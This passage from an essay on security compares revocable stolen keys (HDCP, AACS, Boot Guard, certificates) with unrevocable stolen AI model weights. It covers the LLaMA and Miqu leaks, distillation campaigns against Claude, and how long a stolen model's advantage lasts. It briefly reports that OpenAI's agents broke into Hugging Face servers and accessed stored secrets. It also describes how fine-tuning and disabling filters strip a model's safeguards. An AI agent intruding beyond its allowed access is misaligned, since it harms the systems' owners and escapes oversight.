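Without such a log, the owner's safest response is to issue a hard revocation and then sign every program again. The thief's signatures then fail on any computer that receives the revocation, but the company and its customers have to do a great deal of work. CAs' preference for soft revocation suggests that most owners want to avoid that work.

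### Film discs and video cables

Blu-ray discs use a copy-protection system called AACS, whose designers assumed that thieves would extract keys from players. Each licensed player has its own set of secret keys. A disc contains an encrypted film and a block of data that the player uses with its secret keys to compute the film's key. If someone publishes one player's keys, the licensing body designs a new block that those keys can't process, and film studios put it on future discs. Other players can still play them, but an affected software player needs an update with new keys.

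This revocation doesn't need an internet connection, because new discs carry the new block. But discs already in people's homes still have the old block, so the stolen keys can open them forever. Once someone has decrypted a film, the copy is an ordinary video file that plays without any key.

The AACS licensing body used revocation in 2007, after hobbyists extracted keys from player software for PCs. Around the time the new discs reached the shops, somebody published a key that opened them too. AACS can limit how long a stolen key works on new films, but each round of revocation protects only films released after it.

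A second system, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), encrypts the picture on the cable between the player and the television. *High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2003), the specification from its licensing company, Digital Content Protection LLC, describes a similar plan. Every television has its own private keys and a public identifier. If someone extracts a television's keys, the company adds that television's identifier to a signed list delivered with films. The player checks the list and does not send the picture to any device on it.

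The plan failed because every device's keys came from one master key. Each HDCP device has a 40-bit identifier, with 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a private key made of 40 large numbers. When a player and a television connect, they exchange identifiers. Each adds up its own private numbers in the positions where the other's identifier has a one. Both get the same total, which they use as a shared secret.

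The totals match because the licensing company calculates all private keys from the same secret 40-by-40 grid of numbers, S. If a device's identifier is v, its private key is S × v. The player's total is then (S × v₁) · v₂ and the television's is (S × v₂) · v₁, where the dot means multiplying the two rows position by position and adding up the results. The two are equal if S is symmetric about its diagonal. (All the sums are remainders after division by 2^56.)

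Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in 2001, in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, that this was far too simple. Each device's private key reveals some information about S, and an attacker with the keys from 40 suitable devices could recover all of S in seconds on a desktop computer by solving simultaneous equations. Forty randomly chosen devices would be enough about 30% of the time, and fifty 99.9% of the time. An attacker wouldn't have to break open any devices, because manufacturers could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000.

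In September 2010 somebody posted the master key online, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Revocation had depended on the licensing company being the only source of valid keys. With the master key, anyone could choose an identifier that wasn't on the revocation list and calculate the matching private key. About 138 billion identifiers have the required 20 ones, so a maker of unlicensed devices could switch to another identifier each time one was revoked, and blocking them all would also have blocked every legitimate television.

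Crosby and colleagues had described a device that would be even harder to block. It repeats the identifier the player has just sent and calculates the matching key on the spot, so the player could block that identifier only by blocking its own. This works only if players and televisions get their keys from the same grid, which the researchers assumed but couldn't confirm.

HDCP also lacked forward secrecy. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that someone who saw two devices connect could use the master key to work out their private keys, then use those to derive the key that encrypted the picture. The leak therefore exposed old recordings of the signal as well as new ones.

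The licensing company couldn't rotate HDCP's master key without giving every device new private keys, and a television with old keys wouldn't have worked with a new player. It could introduce a different system for future products, and a separate version 2 of HDCP existed by August 2012, when the blog post *Reposted* (2012) examined its design. But manufacturers would have struggled to sell players that didn't work with the televisions people already owned.

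The leak was a complete technical failure for HDCP but did little visible damage. Intel didn't propose replacing anything. TechSpot reported that Intel expected several hundred licensed manufacturers to keep using HDCP and said it could take legal action against anyone who sold devices based on the leak. Princeton CITP also expected little to change for consumers, arguing that HDCP had always been more useful for controlling the electronics market than for security. That seems fair, since people who wanted to copy films could already attack AACS and get the original file from the disc.

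### Keys burned into a computer

A leaked signing key for firmware, the first software a computer runs when it starts, could do more harm, because malicious firmware runs before the operating system and can hide from it. Intel Boot Guard is meant to stop a computer from starting with firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed.

*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, describes the chain of checks. The manufacturer burns a hash (a short fingerprint) of its public key into fuses in the computer's chipset. When the computer starts, Boot Guard uses this hash to check a signed file that contains the hash of a second public key. It then uses the second key to verify another file, which contains the hash of the first block of firmware. If everything matches, the firmware runs.

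Nobody can restore a blown fuse, so malware can't replace the manufacturer's hash with an attacker's. The manufacturer can't replace it either.

In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a Taiwanese computer manufacturer, and later released 1.5 terabytes of stolen data. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that the data included four Boot Guard private keys, which affected 116 MSI devices. Binarly, where Matrosov and Pagani work, gave the number of devices as 166 in July 2023. This was probably a typing error, because the company's earlier count was also 116 (Help Net Security, *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*).

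Anyone with these keys can sign altered firmware that the affected computers will accept as MSI's own. MSI could use new keys in future models, but the old models will accept only firmware that matches the hash in their fuses, so even MSI's genuine updates for them depend on a key that criminals also have.

The attacker still has to get the firmware onto the computer, either through physical access or by taking over software that has permission to install updates. MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its official website, which is sensible but doesn't protect someone whose computer an attacker already controls. If Boot Guard still worked, it would reject the attacker's firmware at the next restart.

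Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani searched their collection of firmware for leaked Boot Guard keys and still found them in 2025 releases. Some of the keys came from the MSI theft and others from a 2022 leak that affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In slides for a conference that October, they explained that the keys remain in use because the hash is in the hardware and "cannot be changed".

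Another leak that they studied had a much better outcome. Secure Boot is a separate check that runs later in the start-up process, and the key at the top of its chain is in memory that a firmware update can rewrite. In 2024 Binarly found that about 10% of the firmware in its collection used test keys, many of them labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of one had been publicly available on GitHub for months. After Binarly announced this, manufacturers stopped using the keys, and by October 2025 it was finding almost no new firmware with the problem. (Older computers remain at risk until their owners install an update.)

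Manufacturers still leak keys that are harder to replace. In 2025 Binarly learned that Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands, had included two Boot Guard private keys in a firmware package that anyone could download. Clevo withdrew the package but had announced no remedy for existing computers by mid-October, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025).

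### From replaceable to beyond recall

The table lists thefts roughly from most to least recoverable. The order is partly a judgement, because it is hard to compare a fixed set of old recordings with a lasting ability to sign firmware. Model weights would come below the last row, since a thief can run them without needing anyone else's equipment to accept them.

| What the thief has | The owner's best response | What the thief keeps |
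|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's login signing key | Stop accepting it on Microsoft's own servers | Emails already downloaded |
| SecurID seeds | Replace the tokens and the seeds on customers' servers | Anything taken before the replacement |
| A website's key, with forward secrecy | Replace the key and revoke the certificate | Data already collected, and the ability to fool browsers that miss the revocation until the certificate expires |
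| A Secure Boot test key | Send out firmware with a new key | Access to computers that nobody updates |
| A code-signing key | Make a hard revocation and sign every program again | Computers already infected, and valid signatures wherever the revocation doesn't arrive |
| SIM card keys | Issue new cards | The ability to decrypt calls recorded earlier |
| A decryption key, without forward secrecy | Use a new key from now on | The ability to decrypt everything recorded or copied under the old key |
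| A Blu-ray player's keys | Block them on new discs | Films already copied, and the ability to decrypt discs already sold |
| MSI's Boot Guard keys | Use new keys in future models | The ability to sign firmware for affected computers for as long as they last |
| The HDCP master key | Introduce a new system for future devices | The ability to make working keys for every device that still accepts the old system |

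## Why can stolen model weights not be revoked?

Even the leaked HDCP master key will be worthless if manufacturers ever abandon HDCP. A thief with a model's weights doesn't depend on other people's equipment in this way. This is the main reason to think nobody can revoke a stolen copy.

### From signatures to answers

A signature is valuable because of who appears to have made it. Once browsers reject the shop's old certificate, the thief in the café gains nothing by signing with the stolen key.

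A model's output is valuable for its content. If a model finds a security flaw in a program, the flaw is real wherever the model ran. The holder's own machine does all the arithmetic and never needs another computer to confirm that the copy is legitimate, so there is no relying party that could later refuse to accept it. In this respect, stolen weights resemble a stolen decryption key whose thief has already copied the encrypted files.

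The four measures that work against stolen keys therefore don't work against stolen weights. Revocation and distrust fail because there is nobody to notify. Rotation would mean training a new model, which would not change the thief's copy. Deleting the original would deprive only its owner of the model.

An expiry date wouldn't stop someone from using stolen weights either. A browser compares a certificate's end date with the clock on the customer's device, which the thief in the café doesn't control. A developer could train a model to refuse all requests after a certain date, but the model gets the date from the text it receives, and whoever runs the stolen copy can write any date there.

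*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for all users at once, which it could do because it ran the model on its own servers. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can make such a model harder to find by no longer offering it, but Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

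Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) agree in the *International AI Safety Report* that released weights "cannot be recalled". They wrote the report with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Both teams were discussing models that developers had published on purpose, but a stolen copy runs in the same way.

### Licence checks and built-in refusals

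A thief who controls the computer can get around a check built into the developer's software. For example, the software might contact the developer's server every morning and start the model only if the server approves. This arrangement resembles having a relying party, and it might well stop a customer whose subscription has run out. A thief, however, can delete the check or load the weights into another program. Free programs already run many kinds of model, and a competent programmer could adapt one.

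Revocation works for keys largely because the relying party wants it to. The shop's customers want their browsers to reject an impostor, and Microsoft wants its mail servers to reject forged tokens. With stolen weights, only the thief could run the check, and the thief doesn't want it. The film industry had a similar problem with the owners of Blu-ray players, who often didn't want to enforce copy protection.

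Safeguards outside the model also fail once the weights are stolen. Developers often run separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, but Casper and colleagues call these "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the weights. The developer also can't monitor how the stolen copy is used, because requests to it don't reach the developer.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is part of the weights, so a thief copies it too, but can remove it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to drop their safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

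### Complete, readable and runnable

All this assumes that the thief has a complete copy, can read it and can run it. None of these is automatic.

A complete copy of a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, takes up a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and at a tenth of that speed it takes most of a day. A website's private key fits in about two kilobytes and can be sent almost instantly. The developer of a large model therefore has a better chance than a website's operator of noticing a theft in progress and stopping it.

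An interrupted theft may be of little use to the thief, because each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it, and a long gap in the middle would ruin the output of every later layer. A thief with nearly all the weights could perhaps repair small gaps with further training. But a thief can send the data slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic, and an employee could carry a terabyte out on a pocket-sized drive.

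The thief also needs a readable copy. Weights encrypted on disk are useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But processors normally calculate with decrypted weights, so an intruder who takes over a machine while it is running the model may be able to copy them from memory. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes hardware that would protect the weights even then.

The third condition is hardware. To run the trillion-parameter model at a good speed, the thief needs to fit the whole terabyte into fast memory. Nvidia's H200, a processor made for AI data centres, has 141 gigabytes. Manufacturers sell servers with eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total, so one server can hold the model with 128 gigabytes left for the text and other working data. These servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, but many cloud companies rent them out by the hour.

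If the model uses all its weights for every token, the server has to read a terabyte from memory to generate each one. An H200 can read up to 4.8 terabytes per second. Eight of them could therefore produce at most about 38 tokens, or 29 words, per second for one user, which is faster than most people read.

A thief on a smaller budget has other options:

- Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts the memory to 500 gigabytes, usually at some cost in quality.
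- Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. If the fraction is 5%, each token requires reading 50 gigabytes. An ordinary server with a terabyte of cheaper memory, which it can read at perhaps half a terabyte per second, could then manage about ten tokens per second at best.

These are upper limits, and real systems are slower. Even so, one person or a small group could probably run a very large stolen model privately. Offering it to millions of people would take thousands of processors, so a shortage of computing power would hinder a thief who wanted to run a commercial service much more than one who wanted to use the model for a single harmful project.

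The thief also needs to know the model's architecture and have some expertise in machine learning. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting weights, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That may underestimate the difficulty for an amateur working with an unusual architecture, but it seems right for a state or a rival AI company.

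### LLaMA on BitTorrent

The best-known leak of a model's weights followed a limited release. On 24 February 2023, Meta invited researchers at universities, government agencies and other organisations to apply for non-commercial access to its LLaMA models, and said it would consider applications case by case. A week later, someone posted a link to the complete set of models on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

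The link was for BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, and the file remains available as long as some participants stay connected. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page for the project.

The files were small by current standards. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, all four take up about 236 gigabytes. Rounded to half a byte per parameter, the smallest needs 3.5 gigabytes and fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The leaked copies easily met all three conditions.

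People soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta filed takedown requests. In one public notice, dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the models, and to act against the account behind it. Other users had copied the project, and Meta's agent claimed, after looking at a sample, that most of the copies also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects.

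GitHub's response was quick and fairly thorough, but it didn't have the effect of a revocation. Once Microsoft's servers stopped accepting the 2016 key, no copy of it could be used to get into Microsoft's email. Removing llama-dl from GitHub only made LLaMA slightly harder to get, and anyone who already had the weights could keep using them. GitHub also had no control over BitTorrent, where Meta would have had to find the participants one by one.

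In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. Their letter (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023) described the model as "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". They asked what Meta had done to track the copies and limit the damage, and requested any takedown notices it had sent. They expected models like LLaMA to remain available to criminals permanently.

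The senators' examples of harm were modest. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Researchers at Stanford University had built a chatbot from it, called Alpaca, and took it down soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it was running the chatbot itself. Taking Alpaca offline had no effect on the LLaMA weights in other people's hands. (Alpaca isn't evidence of what the leak made possible, either, since university researchers were the people Meta had meant to have LLaMA.)

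The LLaMA leak is a poor test of what a determined owner could achieve. Nevo pointed out that Meta gave the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company aimed to share such models with researchers so that they could evaluate them. A company that regarded the leak as a disaster would presumably have gone to court and pursued the people sharing the files, but it's hard to see how even legal action would have reached every copy after the first few days.

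### Mistral asks for credit

The second leak, in January 2024, was of a model from the French company Mistral that became known as Miqu. Mistral published the weights of its smaller models and charged for access to the larger ones. Miqu was similar to Mistral Medium, one of the paid models, and was more capable than any model Mistral had released openly.

Mistral had given the weights to some of its customers. According to its chief executive, an "overenthusiastic employee" of one customer uploaded them anonymously to Hugging Face. The chief executive responded there by jokingly suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. The company doesn't seem to have asked for a takedown.

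Joking was perhaps sensible, because a takedown would have drawn attention to the file without recovering it. It was also easier for Mistral to joke because it supported open-weight models in general and, by its own account, had distributed this model quite freely.

Both leaks probably came from someone who had permission to have the weights, or from someone close to such a person. Developers of the most capable models share them much less freely, but their own employees need access. Nevo gave an example in which 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure of each employee that they would never leak them. The chance that nobody leaks the weights is then 0.98^50, or about 36%. This calculation treats the employees as independent, and it treats a 2% doubt about someone's character as a 2% chance of a leak, which is probably too pessimistic. Still, a company can replace a signing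 key that an employee leaks, but it can't revoke leaked weights, so it needs every employee with access to them to be trustworthy.

### No confirmed theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one or two leaks. These findings are consistent if theft means taking weights from a developer that was trying to keep them secret, because Meta and Mistral had given theirs to outsiders, and someone then passed them on. The distinction doesn't affect revocation, since people who downloaded the leaked files could run them just as well as a thief could.

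The clean record is only weak evidence that the weights of leading models are safe. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are known because the leakers posted the weights publicly. A government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer would still have the original and might not notice. Storm-0558 read officials' email for a month before anyone noticed. A developer that discovered a theft might not announce it. But a criminal gang that had stolen weights would probably have tried to sell them or demand a ransom by now, and some of those attempts would have become public.

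No theft seems to have been confirmed since then. The closest case is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). Owners can replace such secrets, and there is no public sign that the agents copied unreleased weights. But the attack showed that intruders could enter a leading AI company's network, where such weights are kept.

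### Learning from the answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid customers to use the answers to train competing models.

A developer does have a relying party when someone tries to copy its model by distillation, because every question has to go through the developer's servers, which can refuse to answer. Even so, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

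| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewording politically sensitive questions to suit censors |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, and interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

The companies collected more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that could have led to a given response, which produced training examples of how to reason. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria so it could use the grades to train its own model.

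Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller opened another. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so losing one made little difference.

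Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to the new version within 24 hours.

In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also wrote that if an American company blocked one route, the Chinese companies' software automatically switched to another.

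The Chinese government rejects this kind of accusation. Its embassy called a similar one from the White House in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its disclosure to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported.

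At least one detail in the agencies' advisory looks wrong. It says DeepSeek's collection ran from late 2024 to mid-2025, but its list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This may be just a mistake about dates, and Anthropic's records support the general charge. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

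It's harder to say how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of their development. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said more cautiously that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be well under 1% of the total. But a small amount of carefully chosen data can have a large effect on particular skills when used late in training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude can't account for much of its models' general ability, though they may have noticeably improved the models' reasoning.

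Distillation is slower and less complete than stealing the weights. The rival needs its own model and the computing power to train it, and it mainly acquires the skills it asked about. The developer can also watch for suspicious patterns and interfere during the copying. The agencies recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Anthropic is working on a similar countermeasure that wouldn't affect honest customers, though this may be difficult when a reseller mixes their requests with the distillers'. Someone who has copied the weights has the whole model at once, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about, and no longer needs the developer's servers.

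After the copying, though, the developer is in much the same position in both cases. Closing an account, like cancelling a stolen access key, stops new requests immediately, but the rival still has the old answers on its disks. Once the rival trains on them, their influence is spread through the weights of its model, which the developer has never controlled. If the rival publishes those weights, anyone can copy them. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had finished its model and could close every account it found, but it could not take back the answers MiniMax had already collected.

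## How much value does a stolen model lose when better models follow?

MiniMax could switch to a new version of Claude as soon as Anthropic released it, but a thief who has copied a model's weights has only the version they stole, even after the developer trains better ones.

A stolen copy of an old model still works as well as it did before a newer model replaced it. Key rotation, which this succession resembles a little, is meant to make the old key useless.

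The copy may even become more useful. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says AI suddenly got much better at finding bugs in Firefox because the models improved and because Mozilla improved its techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering their output. A thief could apply many of the same techniques to an old model.

Better models reduce the thief's advantage over other people. A company that steals a model to sell a competing chatbot will lose customers once better chatbots are available. But a criminal who steals the same model to break into a hospital's network only needs it to be good enough to get in, and better models don't change that unless the hospital uses them to improve its defences.

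### How fast the advantage fades

Suppose the best models improve by r points a year on some scale of capability, and the thief's own best model is L years behind them. On the day of the theft, the stolen model is rL points better than the thief's own. After t years, the thief's own models have improved by rt points, so the copy is r(L − t) points better than what the thief would have had anyway, and after L years it is no better.

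The thief's total gain over the whole period is rL²/2, so a thief who starts twice as far behind gains four times as much.

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests of AI models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162. Epoch AI found, using data from 1 September 2026, that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The earlier trend, for models without the step-by-step "reasoning" training that became common at that time, was 6 points a year.

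For L, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, the model gives these results:

| The thief's own models trail by | Gain on the day of the theft | Gain left after three months | Gain gone after |
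|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight average) | 4.7 points | 1.2 points | 4 months |
| 7 months (Chinese average) | 8.2 points | 4.7 points | 7 months |
| 14 months (largest Chinese gap) | 16.3 points | 12.8 points | 14 months |

The first row applies to many thieves. Anyone with enough computing power can download the best open-weight model, so even a criminal gang that has never trained a model starts only about four months behind. Someone with just a gaming PC starts further back, perhaps by a year, but probably couldn't run a large stolen model at a useful speed.

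Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models, more than the 4.7 points implied by a four-month lag at 14 points a year. This is probably partly because scores rise in jumps. A closed model that passes a given level often scores well above it, so open-weight models can be only a few months behind and still trail by many points. The best score also rose unusually fast in early 2026, by 6.6 points between 11 December and 23 April. A theft in that period might have been worth closer to eight points than five.

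Kimi K3, a more recent case, fits better. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and it scored 157.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level 133 days earlier, on 5 March. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the best model available on its release date, which at 14 points a year is also a lag of a little over four months.

The LLaMA leak is a rough test of how quickly a stolen model's advantage disappears. The largest leaked model scores 109.7 on Epoch AI's index. The first downloadable model on the list to beat it was Llama 2-70B, which scores 113.6, though the margins of error overlap. Meta published Llama 2-70B in July 2023, about four and a half months after the leak. From then on, the leaked copy gave its holders almost nothing they couldn't get lawfully. It still works as well as it did in 2023, but few people worry about it because it is weak by today's standards.

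### The lag depends on the skill

For someone who wants a model for hacking, the relevant lag is how far open-weight models trail in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at six to seven months in October 2026, longer than the lag in general ability. The best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found a somewhat shorter lag for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from February on narrow tasks and matched one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. AISI warned that the shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance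 from just four months ago*. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, so it isn't clear that followers are catching up overall.

The lag can vanish on individual tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Stealing either American model would have gained Z.ai little for finding flaws, but would still have had some value for building attacks.

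### Stealing a model before its release

Epoch AI measures lags from models' release dates, but developers have their models before then. In August 2026, OpenAI described an upcoming model called Astra and said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at this level can, for example, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

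If someone steals a model U years before its release, the gain is r(L + U) points and lasts L + U years. For a thief who is seven months behind, stealing the model a month before release raises the gain from 8.2 points to 9.3.

That one extra point understates the danger. A thief who had taken Astra in August could have used it while hardly any defenders outside OpenAI had access to it, and those defenders might not have known what it could do. Developers sometimes give security teams a new model before the public gets it, and a thief with an early copy reduces or eliminates that head start. Z.ai, for example, planned to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions.

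### If the copy speeds up the thief's research

In the simple model, the thief's own work continues at its old pace. This is probably wrong if the thief is an AI company, because a stolen model can help build the next one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence of how much AI helps. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

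*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and is only 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

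If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI adds 0.8 times the old pace. Suppose a thief seven months behind gets the same boost for as long as the stolen model is better than its own. The thief then catches up with the stolen model in 7/1.8 months, or about 3.9 months instead of seven. The developer advances by 3.9 months in that time, so the thief's new lag is 3.9 months. Even if both then continue at the ordinary pace, the thief stays 3.1 months, or 3.6 points, closer to the developer than it would have been without the theft.

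That is close to a worst case. The thief was presumably already using its own models or open-weight ones for research, so only the stolen model's additional help counts. If that extra boost were 20% instead of 80%, the lag would shrink from seven months to 5.8, and the lasting gain would be 1.4 points.

Anthropic's speed-up also depends on its staff, its computing power and how it uses the models, and a thief might have copied only the weights. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks some of the benefit comes from know-how that isn't in the weights. They also mean that outsiders can't tell how much a stolen model would achieve alone.

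The thief has other ways to make the gain last. It could use the stolen model to generate as many training examples as its processors allow, without the thousands of fake accounts that MiniMax used. It could also train the stolen model further instead of returning to its own. The theft might help for years if the thief was behind because it lacked a few good ideas about training, but a thief short of processors would probably fall behind again as the developer trained larger models.

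A faster pace would also make each month of lag matter more. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment, and the extrapolation depends on an assumption that may well fail. If it held, the stolen model would fall behind the best ones very quickly, but a thief who had used it to get a few months ahead in research could keep a large advantage.

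### Never, then every time

In December 2026, AISI published results that show why an old model can remain dangerous. AISI and the security company SpecterOps had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak path for a model to find, and it followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network.

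| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In about two months, OpenAI's best public model went from never breaking into this network to breaking in every time.

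The decay model's smooth line does not show this kind of step. A gain of five points may be almost worthless to a thief, or it may include the ability to break into a well-defended company. A thief who stole GPT-5.6 Sol in July would not have had that ability, but one who stole GPT-6 Astra in September would have it permanently. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, can break in about three times as fast, but its release would not make a stolen GPT-6 Astra slower or more expensive to run.

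AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't represent what the public can do with them. The results are a better guide to what a thief could do, since a thief can also remove the safeguards.

The tests were easier than a real attack in other ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. The model's success rate at evading detection was 52%, little better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An alert security team might therefore stop many attacks that would have worked in AISI's test.

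### Can newer models protect against older ones?

A stolen model keeps its abilities, but the software it targets can change. If a newer model finds a flaw and the software's maker fixes it, the stolen model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. In this sense, updating software is the closest thing defenders have to revocation, although each update blocks only one route of attack.

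Defenders often get the newer model first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain that better algorithms and cheaper processors reduce the cost of reaching any given level of capability, so more people can reach it over time. But the same improvements let the companies with the most computing power reach higher levels of capability. These companies therefore tend to discover new capabilities first and can warn others or prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

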